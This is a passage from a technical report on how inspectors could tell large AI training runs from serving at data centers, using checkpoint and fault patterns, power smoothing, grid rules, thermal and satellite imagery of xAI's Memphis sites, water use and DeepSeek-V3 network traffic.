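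Engineers don't always follow the formula. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes a run on 504 GPUs with a fault every 56.2 hours. For the training phase in which each save took 18 seconds, the formula gives an interval of 45 minutes, but the job saved every 2.2 hours. It lost an average of 0.98 hours of work in each of 23 abnormal stops. The developers of Ling-1T, a model with a trillion weights, derived an equivalent formula in *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) and chose to save every 48 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues save every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. An inspector should therefore look for regular pauses without expecting a particular interval.

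### Recovery in newer systems

Each fault wastes time on thousands of chips, so engineers have worked to shorten the pauses and restarts. Shorter interruptions leave smaller signs that can be seen from outside.

In asynchronous checkpointing, each chip copies its state to its server's ordinary memory and resumes training while the server sends the copy to storage. Power drops only briefly, and the traffic is spread over a longer period. If the 5.7 TB takes five minutes to write, the rate is 19 GB a second instead of 2,000.

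In-memory checkpointing can avoid the storage system. Google recovered from failures using copies in memory when it trained its first Gemini models, according to *Gemini* (2023). ByteDance's system saves a checkpoint at every step and sends a backup to another server during gaps in the training traffic. This slows training by less than 0.9%. Someone monitoring only the storage links would miss these saves, and on the training network they would be mixed with gradients and other data.

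Hot spares shorten the wait for a replacement. ByteDance keeps tested servers on standby in a low-power mode and wakes them when other servers fail. In tests on 16,384 chips, this made recovery up to 11 times faster. With these methods, a production job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of three months on useful training. Before then, restarts at around that scale had often taken more than ten minutes. *PHOENIX* (2026) combines reserved spare servers with checkpoints in memory to avoid restarting the whole job.

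The most thorough change is to let the job continue without the part that failed. Google did this for Gemini 2.5, which it trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, its own AI chips, in more than one data center. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that a local fault delayed the job by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more, and that the job ran at about 97% of its normal speed until the failed part recovered. Computing took up 93.4% of the run's time.

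Salpekar and colleagues tested a similar method on about 98,000 H100s in four buildings, divided into 12 training replicas that exchange gradients at each step. When they shut down one replica, the whole job stalled for about three minutes and then continued with the other 11. The job lost about 100 more seconds when the replica returned. A software bug added 45 seconds to the first stall, and so did a power smoother, which is a device or program that slows abrupt changes in demand. Salpekar and colleagues give a total of three minutes per fault, which seems to assume that both problems are fixed. A full restart took up to ten minutes.

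The expected fault rate at this scale is one every 18 minutes. With full restarts, the cluster would train for only 8 of those 18 minutes, or 44% of the time. With the new method, it would train at full strength for 8 minutes and with 11 of 12 replicas for another 7, equivalent to full-strength training 80% of the time. Both percentages come from a single large test. The expected fault rate may also be too high, since the rate Meta measured in a job on 32,000 chips would imply one fault about every 50 minutes at this scale.

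From outside, a fault in such a system should appear as a short drop in power across the whole cluster, followed by several minutes at a slightly lower level. In Meta's test, that level would be about 92% of normal if power follows throughput. In Google's system, the first drop may be so short that an inspector could mistake it for a pause between batches of inference.

### Job duration as evidence

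A job that lasts for weeks isn't necessarily training, because serving fleets run for longer. *TENT* reports that the software it describes handled nearly all of one major AI provider's production serving traffic for over a year, on a cluster of about a thousand GPUs. A long training run isn't necessarily a large one. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) gives 36 days of pretraining for a model with 2 billion weights and 49 days for one with 7 billion.

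A two-month training run may appear in the scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, as many shorter jobs, so an inspector who searches for one long job could miss it. In one ByteDance example, faults and manual restarts split a training run on 1,000 GPUs into 28 separate runs in ten days, or about one every nine hours. *BootSeer* (2025) gives other reasons for ending a job, such as a sudden worsening of the model's loss or a more urgent project that needs the chips. The number of chips can also change, and Llama 3 used 8,192 in one configuration and 16,384 in others.

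Synchronization is better evidence of training than duration. If most of a site's power repeatedly falls within seconds, stays low for minutes and returns to nearly the same level, one job probably controls most of the site's chips. The size of the drop also indicates how much of the site that job uses. If the same pattern appears in several buildings at once and the grid did not cause it, the buildings are probably being used to train one model. At a site with a hundred small training jobs, each fault would affect only about 1% of the load and would barely show on the facility meter.

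How often a job stops is a poor guide to its size, because the fault rate per chip differs greatly between clusters. *SPARe* (2026) cites evidence that the time between faults shrinks in proportion to the number of chips, so at the same rate per chip, a job twice as large should fail twice as often.

| Training job | Chips | Hours between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
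| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 | 51,000 |
| Later Meta job (Salpekar and colleagues) | about 32,000 | 2.6 | 83,000 |
| Run in *From Detection to Recovery* | 504 | 56.2 | 28,000 |
| Job reported by Meta, cited in *TrainMover* (2024) | 1,024 | 7.9 | 8,100 |

The last column varies tenfold, so an inspector who calculated the number of chips from the time between stops could be wrong by a factor of about ten.

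The same figures give a rough estimate of how many times a run would stop before reaching a treaty threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100 chip-hours and would stop about 14 times at Llama 3's rate, or between about 8 and 90 times across the rates in the table. A run of 10^22 FLOP takes 7,000 chip-hours and would often finish without a fault. For such a run, an inspector would have to rely on checkpoint pauses and the job's start and end.

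## Power smoothing on Meta's 100-megawatt cluster

Meta and other operators of large training clusters have begun to flatten the power swings that would otherwise show synchronization, checkpoints and restarts on a meter outside the building. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) describe a Meta site that can draw 150 megawatts, despite the paper's title, and holds about 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in five buildings. The site can run training or inference, but they planned its power supply around pretraining, the most demanding workload.

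When one pretraining job occupies most of the chips, they pause at the same time, and the drops in power add up across the site. Each chip has a power limit of 1,020 watts, or about 85 megawatts across the cluster. If the chips' power dropped to between 20% and 75% of that limit, as Patel and colleagues measured on other chips, the site's power would swing by 21 to 68 megawatts. Ardestani and colleagues say such swings can threaten grid stability and may damage the equipment that delivers the power.

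### A program that fills the pauses

Meta smooths power with a small program that runs on every chip alongside the training job and does useless arithmetic whenever the job leaves the chip idle. The team leaves the program on permanently. They considered starting it only when power dropped, but that would have required substantial changes to PyTorch, the software Meta uses for training, and the site's power sensors were too slow to trigger it in time.

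The filler works only on numbers in the chip's registers, the small storage areas next to the arithmetic units, so it takes up no memory that the model needs. By continuously sending instructions to the units that multiply matrices, it can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, or about 66 megawatts across the cluster. The filler also times its own instructions. If they take longer than a preset threshold, the training job is probably using the same part of the chip, so the filler stops using that part.

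The filler slowed training by less than 3%, equivalent to losing at most about 2,500 of the 83,000 chips. On a training cluster that spanned the site, Ardestani and colleagues found that the training pulses were "completely mitigated". This result comes from working hardware at full scale, so it is stronger evidence than the simulations behind most other smoothing methods.

The size of the remaining swings is still unclear. Meta's rack sensors average power over one second and log a value every few seconds, so they would miss faster swings. The size also depends on whether the 800 watts includes the chip's idle power. If it does, each chip could still swing between 800 and 1,020 watts, or about 18 megawatts across the whole cluster.

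Meta does not report how much energy the filler uses. If the job paused for 10% of the time and the filler added 800 watts per chip during those pauses, the filler would use roughly 6.6 megawatts on average, or about 6% of the power Meta budgeted for the racks. An inspector would see a flatter load with a slightly higher average, and would overestimate the amount of training by a similar percentage if they calculated it from energy use alone.

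### What grids need to limit

The Microsoft post by BrijeshW summarizes a 2025 paper of the same name by Choukse, Warrier and colleagues from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. The paper explains what a utility might require of a training site. Some requirements limit how many megawatts per second the site's demand may rise or fall, and how far it may fluctuate before those ramp limits apply. Generators need these limits because they cannot change their output instantly. Nvidia says they can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand.

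Other limits concern frequency. Engineers can break any power trace into sine waves that repeat at different rates, and a utility can restrict the size of the waves within a critical range. In an example from Choukse and colleagues, waves between 0.1 and 20 cycles a second may contain at most 20% of the energy in the fluctuations. In their recording of a large training job on H100 racks, the fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second.

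Parts of the grid have natural frequencies in or near this range. Long transmission lines between regions resonate below one cycle a second, neighboring power plants at about 1 to 2.5, and turbine shafts from about 7 upward. Repeated swings at a natural frequency can build into a much larger oscillation. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida drove an oscillation of about 200 megawatts that ended only when operators took the plant out of service. Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronized part of a large training load could be much bigger than that.

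Training iterations usually repeat at a frequency within the range covered by the grid's limits. An operator who meets those limits therefore also weakens the signal that an inspector would most like to find.

### Power floors and ramp limits in the chips

The GB200 chip has a built-in power-smoothing function, which a cloud provider can set without changing the customer's software. When a job starts, the chip's power climbs no faster than a programmed rate. During pauses in training, the chip burns extra power to stay above a minimum, the power floor. When the job ends or crashes, the chip stays at the floor for a set time, the stop delay, and then ramps down.

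Choukse and colleagues tested this on real GB200s by setting a floor at 65% of the chips' rated power and running an artificial load that alternated between high and low power. For a realistic training load, they simulated a 90% floor on their H100 recording, and total energy use rose by 10.5%.

The chip's power floor cannot be set above 90% of its rated power, and the chip can exceed its rated power by 10% for about 50 milliseconds, so its power can still swing by at least 20% of the rated level. If a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to fluctuate by only 10 megawatts, the chips' smoothing function could not meet the limit alone.

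An inspector might still detect the remaining swing. A meter taking ten readings a second would average away much of the 50-millisecond peaks but could still register a swing of about 10% of the chips' power. Since the chips account for more than half of a server's power, this might be around 5% of the site's total. This estimate assumes that one job occupies nearly the whole site and that its chips use the full range between the floor and their rated power. By comparison, a thousand independent serving replicas would fluctuate by only about 0.6% under the assumptions used for Azure.

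The chip's settings also change how a fault looks in the power data. When a job crashes, power stays at the floor through the stop delay and then declines gradually, instead of falling within seconds. It also climbs gradually after the restart. If the job recovers before the stop delay ends, the site's power may never drop below the floor. Software that only fills the pauses between steps may not have this effect, because restarting the job may stop the filler too.

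Microsoft also built a software smoother called Firefly, which checks the chips' activity every millisecond and runs filler matrix multiplications on them when activity drops. Firefly could keep the chips at up to 100% of their rated power and slowed training by less than 5%. But it used many CPU cores, and an error in the filler could crash the training job.

### Storage in the rack

Filler work wastes electricity, whereas a battery can return most of what it takes in. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a rack power supply with a battery, built at Stanford University. Inductors and capacitors absorb swings faster than about four cycles a second. The battery handles slower ones by charging when the servers' power draw falls and discharging when it rises, which gives the supply from the grid time to adjust.

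If R is the power the servers draw and G is the power the rack takes from the grid, the battery's control rule amounts to

dG/dt = β(R − G)

where β is 0.1 per second in the prototype. The wider the gap between R and G, the faster G moves toward R, but never by more than 10% of the rack's rated power per second. After a sudden drop, G takes about 30 seconds to settle.

The rule also determines how much of a regular swing gets past the battery. For a cycle that repeats every T seconds, the share that remains on the grid side is

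1 / √(1 + (2π/(βT))²)

| Length of cycle | Example | Share of the swing left on the grid side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Typical iteration cadence | 1.6% |
| 6.2 seconds | Step time assumed for Llama 3.1 405B | 10% |
| 22 seconds | Largest dips in Microsoft's recording | 33% |
| 60 seconds | Slow batch or repeated pause | 69% |

These values are calculated rather than measured, with each swing approximated as a smooth wave. By this calculation, EasyRider would almost erase swings that repeat every second but leave part of slower ones. Checkpoint pauses would also remain visible. If the servers' power dropped by 80% of the rack's rating for three seconds, the power from the grid would fall by about 21% of the rating and then recover over half a minute. In a 30-second pause, it would fall by 76% of the rating.

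The prototype supplies 10 kilowatts, about a fifth of what one of Meta's racks needs. Jensen and colleagues tested it with a scaled version of Microsoft's recording and with power readings from two older GPUs training a small language model. In the reported ramp-rate test, it kept changes in power on the grid side below 10% a second. In a short test, it also used 19% less energy than filler software, but much of the difference came from the filler's 41-second warm-up, so the saving could be quite different over a run of several weeks. The team calculated its results for whole data centers by assuming that every rack has its own unit and draws power in the same pattern.

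A battery gradually drifts away from half charge, where it has equal room to absorb and supply power, and software has to bring it back. Jensen and colleagues describe the corrective currents as milliamps, which would be too small for a facility meter to detect. But in their test, the software brought a 74 amp-hour battery from 62% to about 50% in roughly 20 minutes, which takes an average of about 27 amps. A meter near the rack might therefore detect a correction after a long drift. Across a site, corrections at different times would partly cancel out.

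### Facility batteries and the position of the meter

A larger battery where the site connects to the grid can smooth the total load. Jensen and colleagues object that the owner has to pay upfront for enough capacity to cover the whole planned site, and that one failure could expose the grid to all the swings. They think such batteries are better suited to slow changes. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining smoothing in the chips with storage in the racks, and adding site batteries for even larger clusters.

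The size of the battery depends mainly on how fast the grid lets demand change. Suppose a job crashes and its power drops by 80 megawatts. Under EasyRider's rule, the batteries would absorb about 220 kilowatt-hours while the grid adjusted. If demand could fall by only 10 megawatts a minute, the drop would take eight minutes, and the site would have to store or burn about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. Strict ramp limits therefore favor batteries much larger than those needed to hide individual training steps.

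An inspector can bypass storage by choosing where to measure. Apart from losses,

power from the grid = power to the servers + power into the battery

where the last term is negative when the battery discharges. If the servers' power dips by 30 megawatts while the battery starts charging at 30 megawatts, a meter on the incoming supply registers no change. A meter between the battery and the servers registers the full dip. A third meter, on the battery's own cable, registers the same pattern upside down, because the battery charges whenever the chips pause.

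| Smoothing method | Meter at the rack, on the servers' side of any storage | Meter on the incoming supply |
|---|---|---|
| Filler program or power floor | Already flattened, with a higher average | Flattened, with a higher average |
| Rack battery | Full training swings | Fast swings nearly gone, slow ones reduced |
| Site battery | Full training swings | Depends on the battery's size and controls |

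Filler work is harder for inspectors to bypass than battery storage because it flattens the power draw at the chip itself. Even a sensor on the chip's supply cable measures training and filler together. Battery storage leaves the original power swings measurable inside the building, so inspectors with access to the halls could still record them. They would need the site's wiring plan, because a meter that covers several racks could be upstream of the racks' batteries and miss the swings.

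The power supplies in Meta's racks consistently gave higher power readings than an oscilloscope or the electrical panels' sensors. Ardestani and colleagues corrected for this by using the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum. An inspector who relied on the uncorrected values would overestimate both energy use and computation, which is another reason to install independent meters.

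### Which grid rules are binding

Texas has adopted a binding rule for large data centers, but it mainly concerns how they respond to grid faults. The state's Public Utility Commission approved it on 9 July 2026, and it took effect on 1 August. The rule appears in the *PUCT Report* (2026) from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. Data centers must stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances. After a deep voltage dip, they must return to at least 90% of their earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Sites already drawing power by 14 November 2025 are exempt unless they later make certain changes, as are some that had signed their connection agreements by then.

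The rule also gives operators an indirect reason to smooth training. During a frequency disturbance, a site "should" keep its consumption within 10% of the level before the disturbance. The ordinary power swings of an unsmoothed training job could take a site outside that range. ERCOT can disconnect a site that fails to ride through a disturbance and endangers the grid. According to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, technology companies say compliance could cost them billions of dollars.

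Under the Texas rule, grid faults should less often cause long collapses in load at newer sites. If an inspector sees a drop that lasts for minutes at one of these sites, it is therefore more likely to come from the computers.

Alberta's grid operator, AESO, limits a data center's ramps to 300 megawatts in 30 minutes, or 10 megawatts a minute, according to *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres* (Safari, Hajian and colleagues, 2026). AESO imposes its requirements through provincial rules and reliability standards, and through a specification for each project that the data center's owner must follow. The guide itself is not binding.

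Alberta's grid is more sensitive than most because it is small, averaging about 10.2 gigawatts of demand, and has only two alternating-current links to its neighbors. AESO's *Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres* gives steep ramps and intermittent loads as reasons for the requirements. If a project's specification applied the 10-megawatt limit to each minute, a 100-megawatt job would take ten minutes to reach full power. Under that limit, if a crash cut the servers' power by 80 megawatts for four minutes, the power drawn from the grid would fall by only 40 megawatts before rising again. An inspector could still see the fault, but would underestimate the job's size by half if they judged it from the drop.

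Elsewhere in North America, much of the pressure comes from recommendations. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) traces it partly to July 2024, when a transmission fault in Northern Virginia caused about 1,500 megawatts of data center load to disconnect within seconds. In September 2025, NERC issued what the paper calls its first formal guidance on the risks of connecting data centers. ESIG, an association of grid engineers and researchers, recommends requirements for ramp rates and for both fast and slow cycling. Neither recommendation binds an operator by itself, but a utility can set its own limits. Choukse and colleagues note that a site that exceeds those limits may have to pay penalties or reduce its consumption.

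### What an inspector can infer from a flat trace

Bashir and colleagues describe inference load as smooth and training load as volatile, but a smooth load is not evidence of serving. Meta's cluster drew power smoothly while pretraining a model, because its operators flattened the load to protect electrical equipment. An inspector who classified every smooth site as a serving site would misclassify it. A smooth load isn't evidence of concealment either, since an operator with nothing to hide has the same engineering and regulatory reasons to flatten it.

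None of these methods would give steady training a daily cycle, but batch inference can lack one too, so a missing cycle wouldn't be enough to identify training. The inspector would still need to measure power on the servers' side of the battery. Where filler work flattens the power at the chips, the inspector would need a different kind of signal.

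## Heat and cooling observed from outside xAI's Memphis site

xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has two large data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Colossus 1 started up in 2024 in a former Electrolux factory, and Colossus 2 followed in 2025. Campaigners, researchers and journalists have studied both sites from aircraft and satellites to learn how much power they can use and whether the equipment is running. They weren't trying to tell training from inference, but their work shows how much an inspector could learn from heat without entering the site.

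### How heat gets from the chip to the air

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through a metal plate on each chip and carries the heat to a heat exchanger, which transfers it to the building's water loop. Pumps move the warm water to equipment outside. A cooling tower evaporates part of the water to cool the rest. An air-cooled chiller uses a compressor, like a refrigerator, and fans blow the heat away. A dry cooler only blows air over the pipes that hold the warm water.

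Over a day, the heat that leaves must match the electricity that the servers use, or the halls would overheat. Over seconds, the water and metal store some of it. If P is the servers' power, Q the rate at which heat leaves and τ the loop's time constant, then approximately

τ × dQ/dt = P − Q

EasyRider's battery follows the same rule with a time constant of 10 seconds. A plausible time constant for a cooling loop is 120 seconds, which corresponds to about 2.9 tonnes of water per megawatt if the water warms by 10°C in the halls. The 120-second figure is an example, not a measurement from Memphis. A site with storage tanks would react more slowly.

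The cooling loop shrinks a power swing that repeats every T seconds by a factor of √(1 + (2πτ/T)²), where τ is the loop's time constant, about two minutes. For a training step of one second, the factor is about 750, so a 30-megawatt swing in the chips' power becomes a 40-kilowatt swing in heat. A daily cycle passes through almost unchanged, about two minutes late. If the power drops once for t seconds, the heat falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of that drop by the end of it.

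| Change in the servers' power | Share that reaches the outdoor equipment |
|---|---|
| Swing repeating every second | 0.13% |
| Batch inference repeating every 85 seconds | 11% |
| Checkpoint pause of 30 seconds | 22% |
| Stop of 10 minutes | 99% |
| Daily cycle | More than 99.9% |

Heat measurements therefore cannot show the iteration cadence, but they can show faults that a site battery hides from the electricity meter. In the earlier example of an 80-megawatt drop lasting four minutes, a ramp limit of 10 megawatts a minute reduced the grid-side drop to 40 megawatts. If a battery absorbed the difference, the heat leaving the site would still fall by about 69 megawatts. Heat measurements have no such advantage for detecting filler work, which warms the water just as training does.

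An inspector inside the cooling plant can calculate the heat from the water's flow rate and the difference between its inlet and outlet temperatures. Removing 100 megawatts with a 10-degree difference takes about 2.4 tonnes of water a second. An error of 0.2 degrees in that difference would change the result by 2%.

### The thermal images of April 2025

xAI powered Colossus 1 partly with gas turbines beside the building. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a legal group that opposed the company's application for an air permit, arranged a flight over the site in March 2025 and counted 35 of them. Memphis's mayor then said xAI had told him that only 15 were operating. SELC sent up a second flight with a thermal camera. According to SELC's *Resistance to Elon Musk’s xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger*, 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off significant heat. SELC's *Inside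 Memphis’ fight against xAI* lists the images under 24 April 2025.

A turbine in storage would be about as warm as its surroundings, so the images support SELC's conclusion that nearly all of the turbines were running. They don't show how much power each one produced, and a turbine that had recently shut down would still be warm. The site's electricity needs make the conclusion more plausible. *Colossus 1*, a page in the research institute Epoch AI's database of data centers, puts the power of the site's computing equipment at 278 megawatts from February 2025. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the local utility was supplying 150 megawatts in May. If all the chips were busy, the turbines would have had to generate the other 128 megawatts, plus whatever the cooling needed.

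SELC gave notice on 17 June that it intended to sue, and says xAI then removed the unpermitted turbines. The county approved 15 turbines in July, and FAS found 12 in a satellite image from 19 October. The news organization Floodlight later flew a thermal drone over Southaven, Mississippi, where turbines generate power for Colossus 2. The MacArthur Foundation's *Unpermitted Turbines Fueling AI Data Centers and Polluting Communities* says the flight found more than a dozen unpermitted turbines in use.

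Thermal images can also show that a finished building is idle, when an ordinary photograph would show only that its cooling units are installed. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, a company that sells monitoring data, describes a drone survey of a 50-megawatt data center building in Vineland with a reported startup date of October 2025. The rooftop cooling units were installed but uniformly cold, so SynMax concluded that the building was not yet running.

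### Power estimates from chillers and fans

Epoch AI estimates how much power a data center can use by counting its outdoor cooling equipment. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the institute describes a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that predicts each unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and diameter of its fans. The rest is arithmetic:

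IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the whole site's power capacity to its computing equipment's power capacity. Epoch usually sets this ratio at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

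At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit document implied about 212 megawatts. Epoch reports near-perfect agreement in both cases where it could learn the true cooling capacity, although product specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two. Its estimates of IT power are less certain, and it expects 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where Epoch had only another kind of reference figure, such as an estimate based on chip count, its model's results were 77% to 118% of that figure. But Epoch had tuned the model on those figures, so these comparisons don't show how accurate it would be at a new site.

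The largest errors come from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building. The method doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

For Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives a dated series.

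| Date | Cooling equipment | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for 200 MW | Not given |
| 19 October 2025 | Consistent with the power estimate | 239 MW |
| 13 January 2026 | First array of dry coolers almost complete | 239 MW |
| 6 April 2026 | First array running, second half built | 490 MW |
| 15 June 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW | 946 MW |

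SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* independently supports the chiller count, reporting 119 on 22 August 2025, and also estimates roughly 200 megawatts. The power estimates in the last column depend less on satellites than they appear to. Epoch took server power from SpaceX's filing for its share sale, or inferred it from the filing, and multiplied it by 1.14 to account for other computing equipment. Epoch used the cooling equipment as a check, which gave a figure 10% lower for June.

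A rough estimate of a site's cooling can be enough to disprove a greatly exaggerated claim about its power. On 17 January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating as the first gigawatt training cluster. Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* that satellite images suggested the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Even at twice that figure, the site would have fallen well short of a gigawatt.

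Cooling capacity limits sustained computing but doesn't show how much of that capacity the operator uses. FAS points out that an analyst can count a cooling tower's fans in an ordinary image but cannot determine their speed. Epoch AI lowered its estimate for Colossus 1 from 340 to 268 megawatts in September 2025, while xAI was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and restored it in November. The drop came from a change in equipment and may not match any change in computing.

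For a treaty that limits FLOP, the upper limit alone is little help in assessing a site this large. Epoch estimates that the chips at Colossus 2 are equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. At the useful speed assumed earlier for an H100, they could perform 10^24 operations in about 40 minutes.

### Resolution, revisit times and weather

According to FAS, analysts need pixels of 50 centimeters or smaller to identify a data center's equipment, and smaller than 30 centimeters to make out the small fans on air-cooled chillers. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, enough to follow land clearing and new buildings. A recent high-resolution image can cost several thousand dollars, and clouds may hide the site. Epoch's pages list five such images for each Colossus site. The October and January entries in its Colossus 2 series are nearly three months apart, so a month-long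 training run could begin and end between them.

Thermal images from satellites are coarser. Landsat 9 passes over the same place every 16 days, and its thermal sensor has a resolution of about 100 meters. The MODIS sensor on the Terra satellite observes far more often, but each thermal pixel is about a kilometer wide and would mix a data center with its surroundings. *Optimizing Urban Critical Green Space Development Using Machine Learning* (2025) used MODIS data from Terra's passes at about 10:30 in the morning and at night.

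The British company SatVu builds sharper thermal satellites, and FAS reports that it launched HotSat-2 in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. SatVu (2025) had already released an equally sharp image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* quotes the company's claim that the image reveals which substations and cooling systems are "under load", but this is the seller's own assessment. The method is also limited because heat from Rockdale's bitcoin-mining chips looks no different from the heat of chips training or serving an AI model.

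An inspector needs images from several times of day to find a day-night cycle. The European Space Agency (ESA) says the planned HotSat constellation will measure any building's heat several times a day. But sunlight, wind and air temperature also change how warm a roof or cooling unit appears, so the inspector would have to compare it with similar surfaces nearby before attributing a temperature change to user demand.

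Whether a satellite catches a stop depends mostly on chance. If a training run halted for a full day, Landsat 9 would have a one-in-16 chance of passing over that day, and a one-in-32 chance of a clear view if clouds covered half its passes. Interruptions took up less than 10% of Llama 3's training run, so a single image would have had less than a 10% chance of showing one. The inspector also couldn't tell from one image of a cool site whether it had stopped for ten minutes or was lightly used.

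### Water use

An inspector can also measure how much water a site with cooling towers takes in. Evaporating about 1.5 cubic meters of water removes one megawatt-hour of heat. By February 2026, Colossus 1 relied on cooling towers alone. If its computing equipment ran at the estimated 340 megawatts and all the heat left through evaporation, the site would lose about 12,000 cubic meters of water a day. Actual intake could differ from this calculated figure because some heat leaves as warm air and operators regularly drain and replace water to remove minerals.

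Water use depends on the cooling design as much as on the computing. At Colossus 1, it would have risen when cooling towers replaced chillers, even if the computing load stayed the same. At Colossus 2, where Epoch lists only air-cooled equipment, a water meter would be almost useless for estimating the load. Hot afternoons also increase evaporation, which can give a steady training site a daily cycle in water use similar to the one user demand causes at a serving site.

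| View | Capacity | Whether the site is running | Day-night variation | Long stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary satellite image | Usually within a factor of 1.4, if the cooling is visible | Rarely | No | No |
| Thermal camera on an aircraft or drone | Only by counting units | Yes, during the flight | With repeated flights | Only during a flight |
| Thermal satellite | No | Probably, at large sites | With several clear passes a day | Possibly, if they last for days |
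| Water meter, where towers are in use | Rough minimum | Yes | With hourly readings and weather data | Possibly, if they last for hours |
| Flow and temperature sensors in the cooling plant | Minimum, from the highest reading | Yes | Yes | Yes, from a few minutes |

### Whether training needs more cooling than serving

Going by the peaks measured in Azure, a training site would need a cooling plant about 23% larger than an interactive serving site with the same chips. Estimates of cooling capacity from satellite images are too uncertain for an inspector to detect that difference reliably.

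The difference between training and serving can also disappear, because a site with a full queue of batch inference needs cooling for nearly its maximum power. A company that wants to be able to switch between the two would build enough cooling for the more demanding workload, much as Meta did with the power supply of its GB200 cluster.

Liquid cooling indicates that the chips are packed closely and produce a lot of heat, but companies now use such racks for both training and inference, so it doesn't show which one a site is running. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* defines an AI data center as one that may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. Epoch lists Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI (its current name for xAI) as the users of Colossus 2.

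FAS describes Colossus 1 as one of the world's largest AI training clusters. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all its computing capacity, and Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had begun using the site by 1 June. In mid-June Epoch noted no major changes since February apart from new solar panels. This shows that the entire capacity of a 340-megawatt site can pass to a different AI developer without a visible change in its cooling. It is weak evidence about telling training from serving, because Epoch doesn't report how much of each the two companies ran there.

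### Which sites are large enough to find

Both Memphis sites are far larger than 10 megawatts, the size below which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection unreliable. They take this limit from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample had too few small sites to determine the limit precisely. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities.

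The limit should lie near there because of the cooling equipment that sites of different sizes use. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a group of towers beside such a building stands out. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

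FAS is more cautious even about large sites. It warns that analysts may not be able to identify them without already knowing where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. Both assessments also assume that nobody has tried to hide the site.

A 10-megawatt limit leaves a gap in a treaty that prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s needs only about a megawatt and could complete such a run in a month. Inspectors would have to learn of the cluster from chip sales records, staff or electricity bills before they could install a sensor there.

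## Traffic between machines when DeepSeek-V3 is trained and when it is served

Filler work can flatten a chip's power draw and heat output, but it sends nothing over the network, so traffic between machines gives an inspector a separate signal. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published enough detail to compare training and serving of one model on the same type of chip. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the company trained the model and first served it. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) adds timings of the training step. *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, a page by the cloud vendor Atlas Cloud, reproduces DeepSeek's account of its live service in February 2025. These sources give layouts, timings and number formats but no recordings of network traffic, so the traffic volumes have to be calculated.

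DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights in 61 layers. In 58 of the layers, each token passes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 routed experts, which the model selects for each token. Zhao and colleagues put training at about 250 billion floating-point operations (FLOP) per token. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited it. The pretraining run lasted less than two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between the chips in a server.

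### How DeepSeek groups the chips

For training, DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages of 128 chips each. Within a stage, each group of 64 chips on eight servers shares one set of experts, so each stage has two sets. For serving, DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on separate machines.

| | Training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips working together | 2,048 | 32 | 320 in 2024, 144 in 2025 |
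| Servers | 256 | 4 | 40 in 2024, 18 in 2025 |
| Chips sharing one set of experts | 64 | 32 | 320 in 2024, 144 in 2025 |
| Pipeline stages | 16 | None | None |
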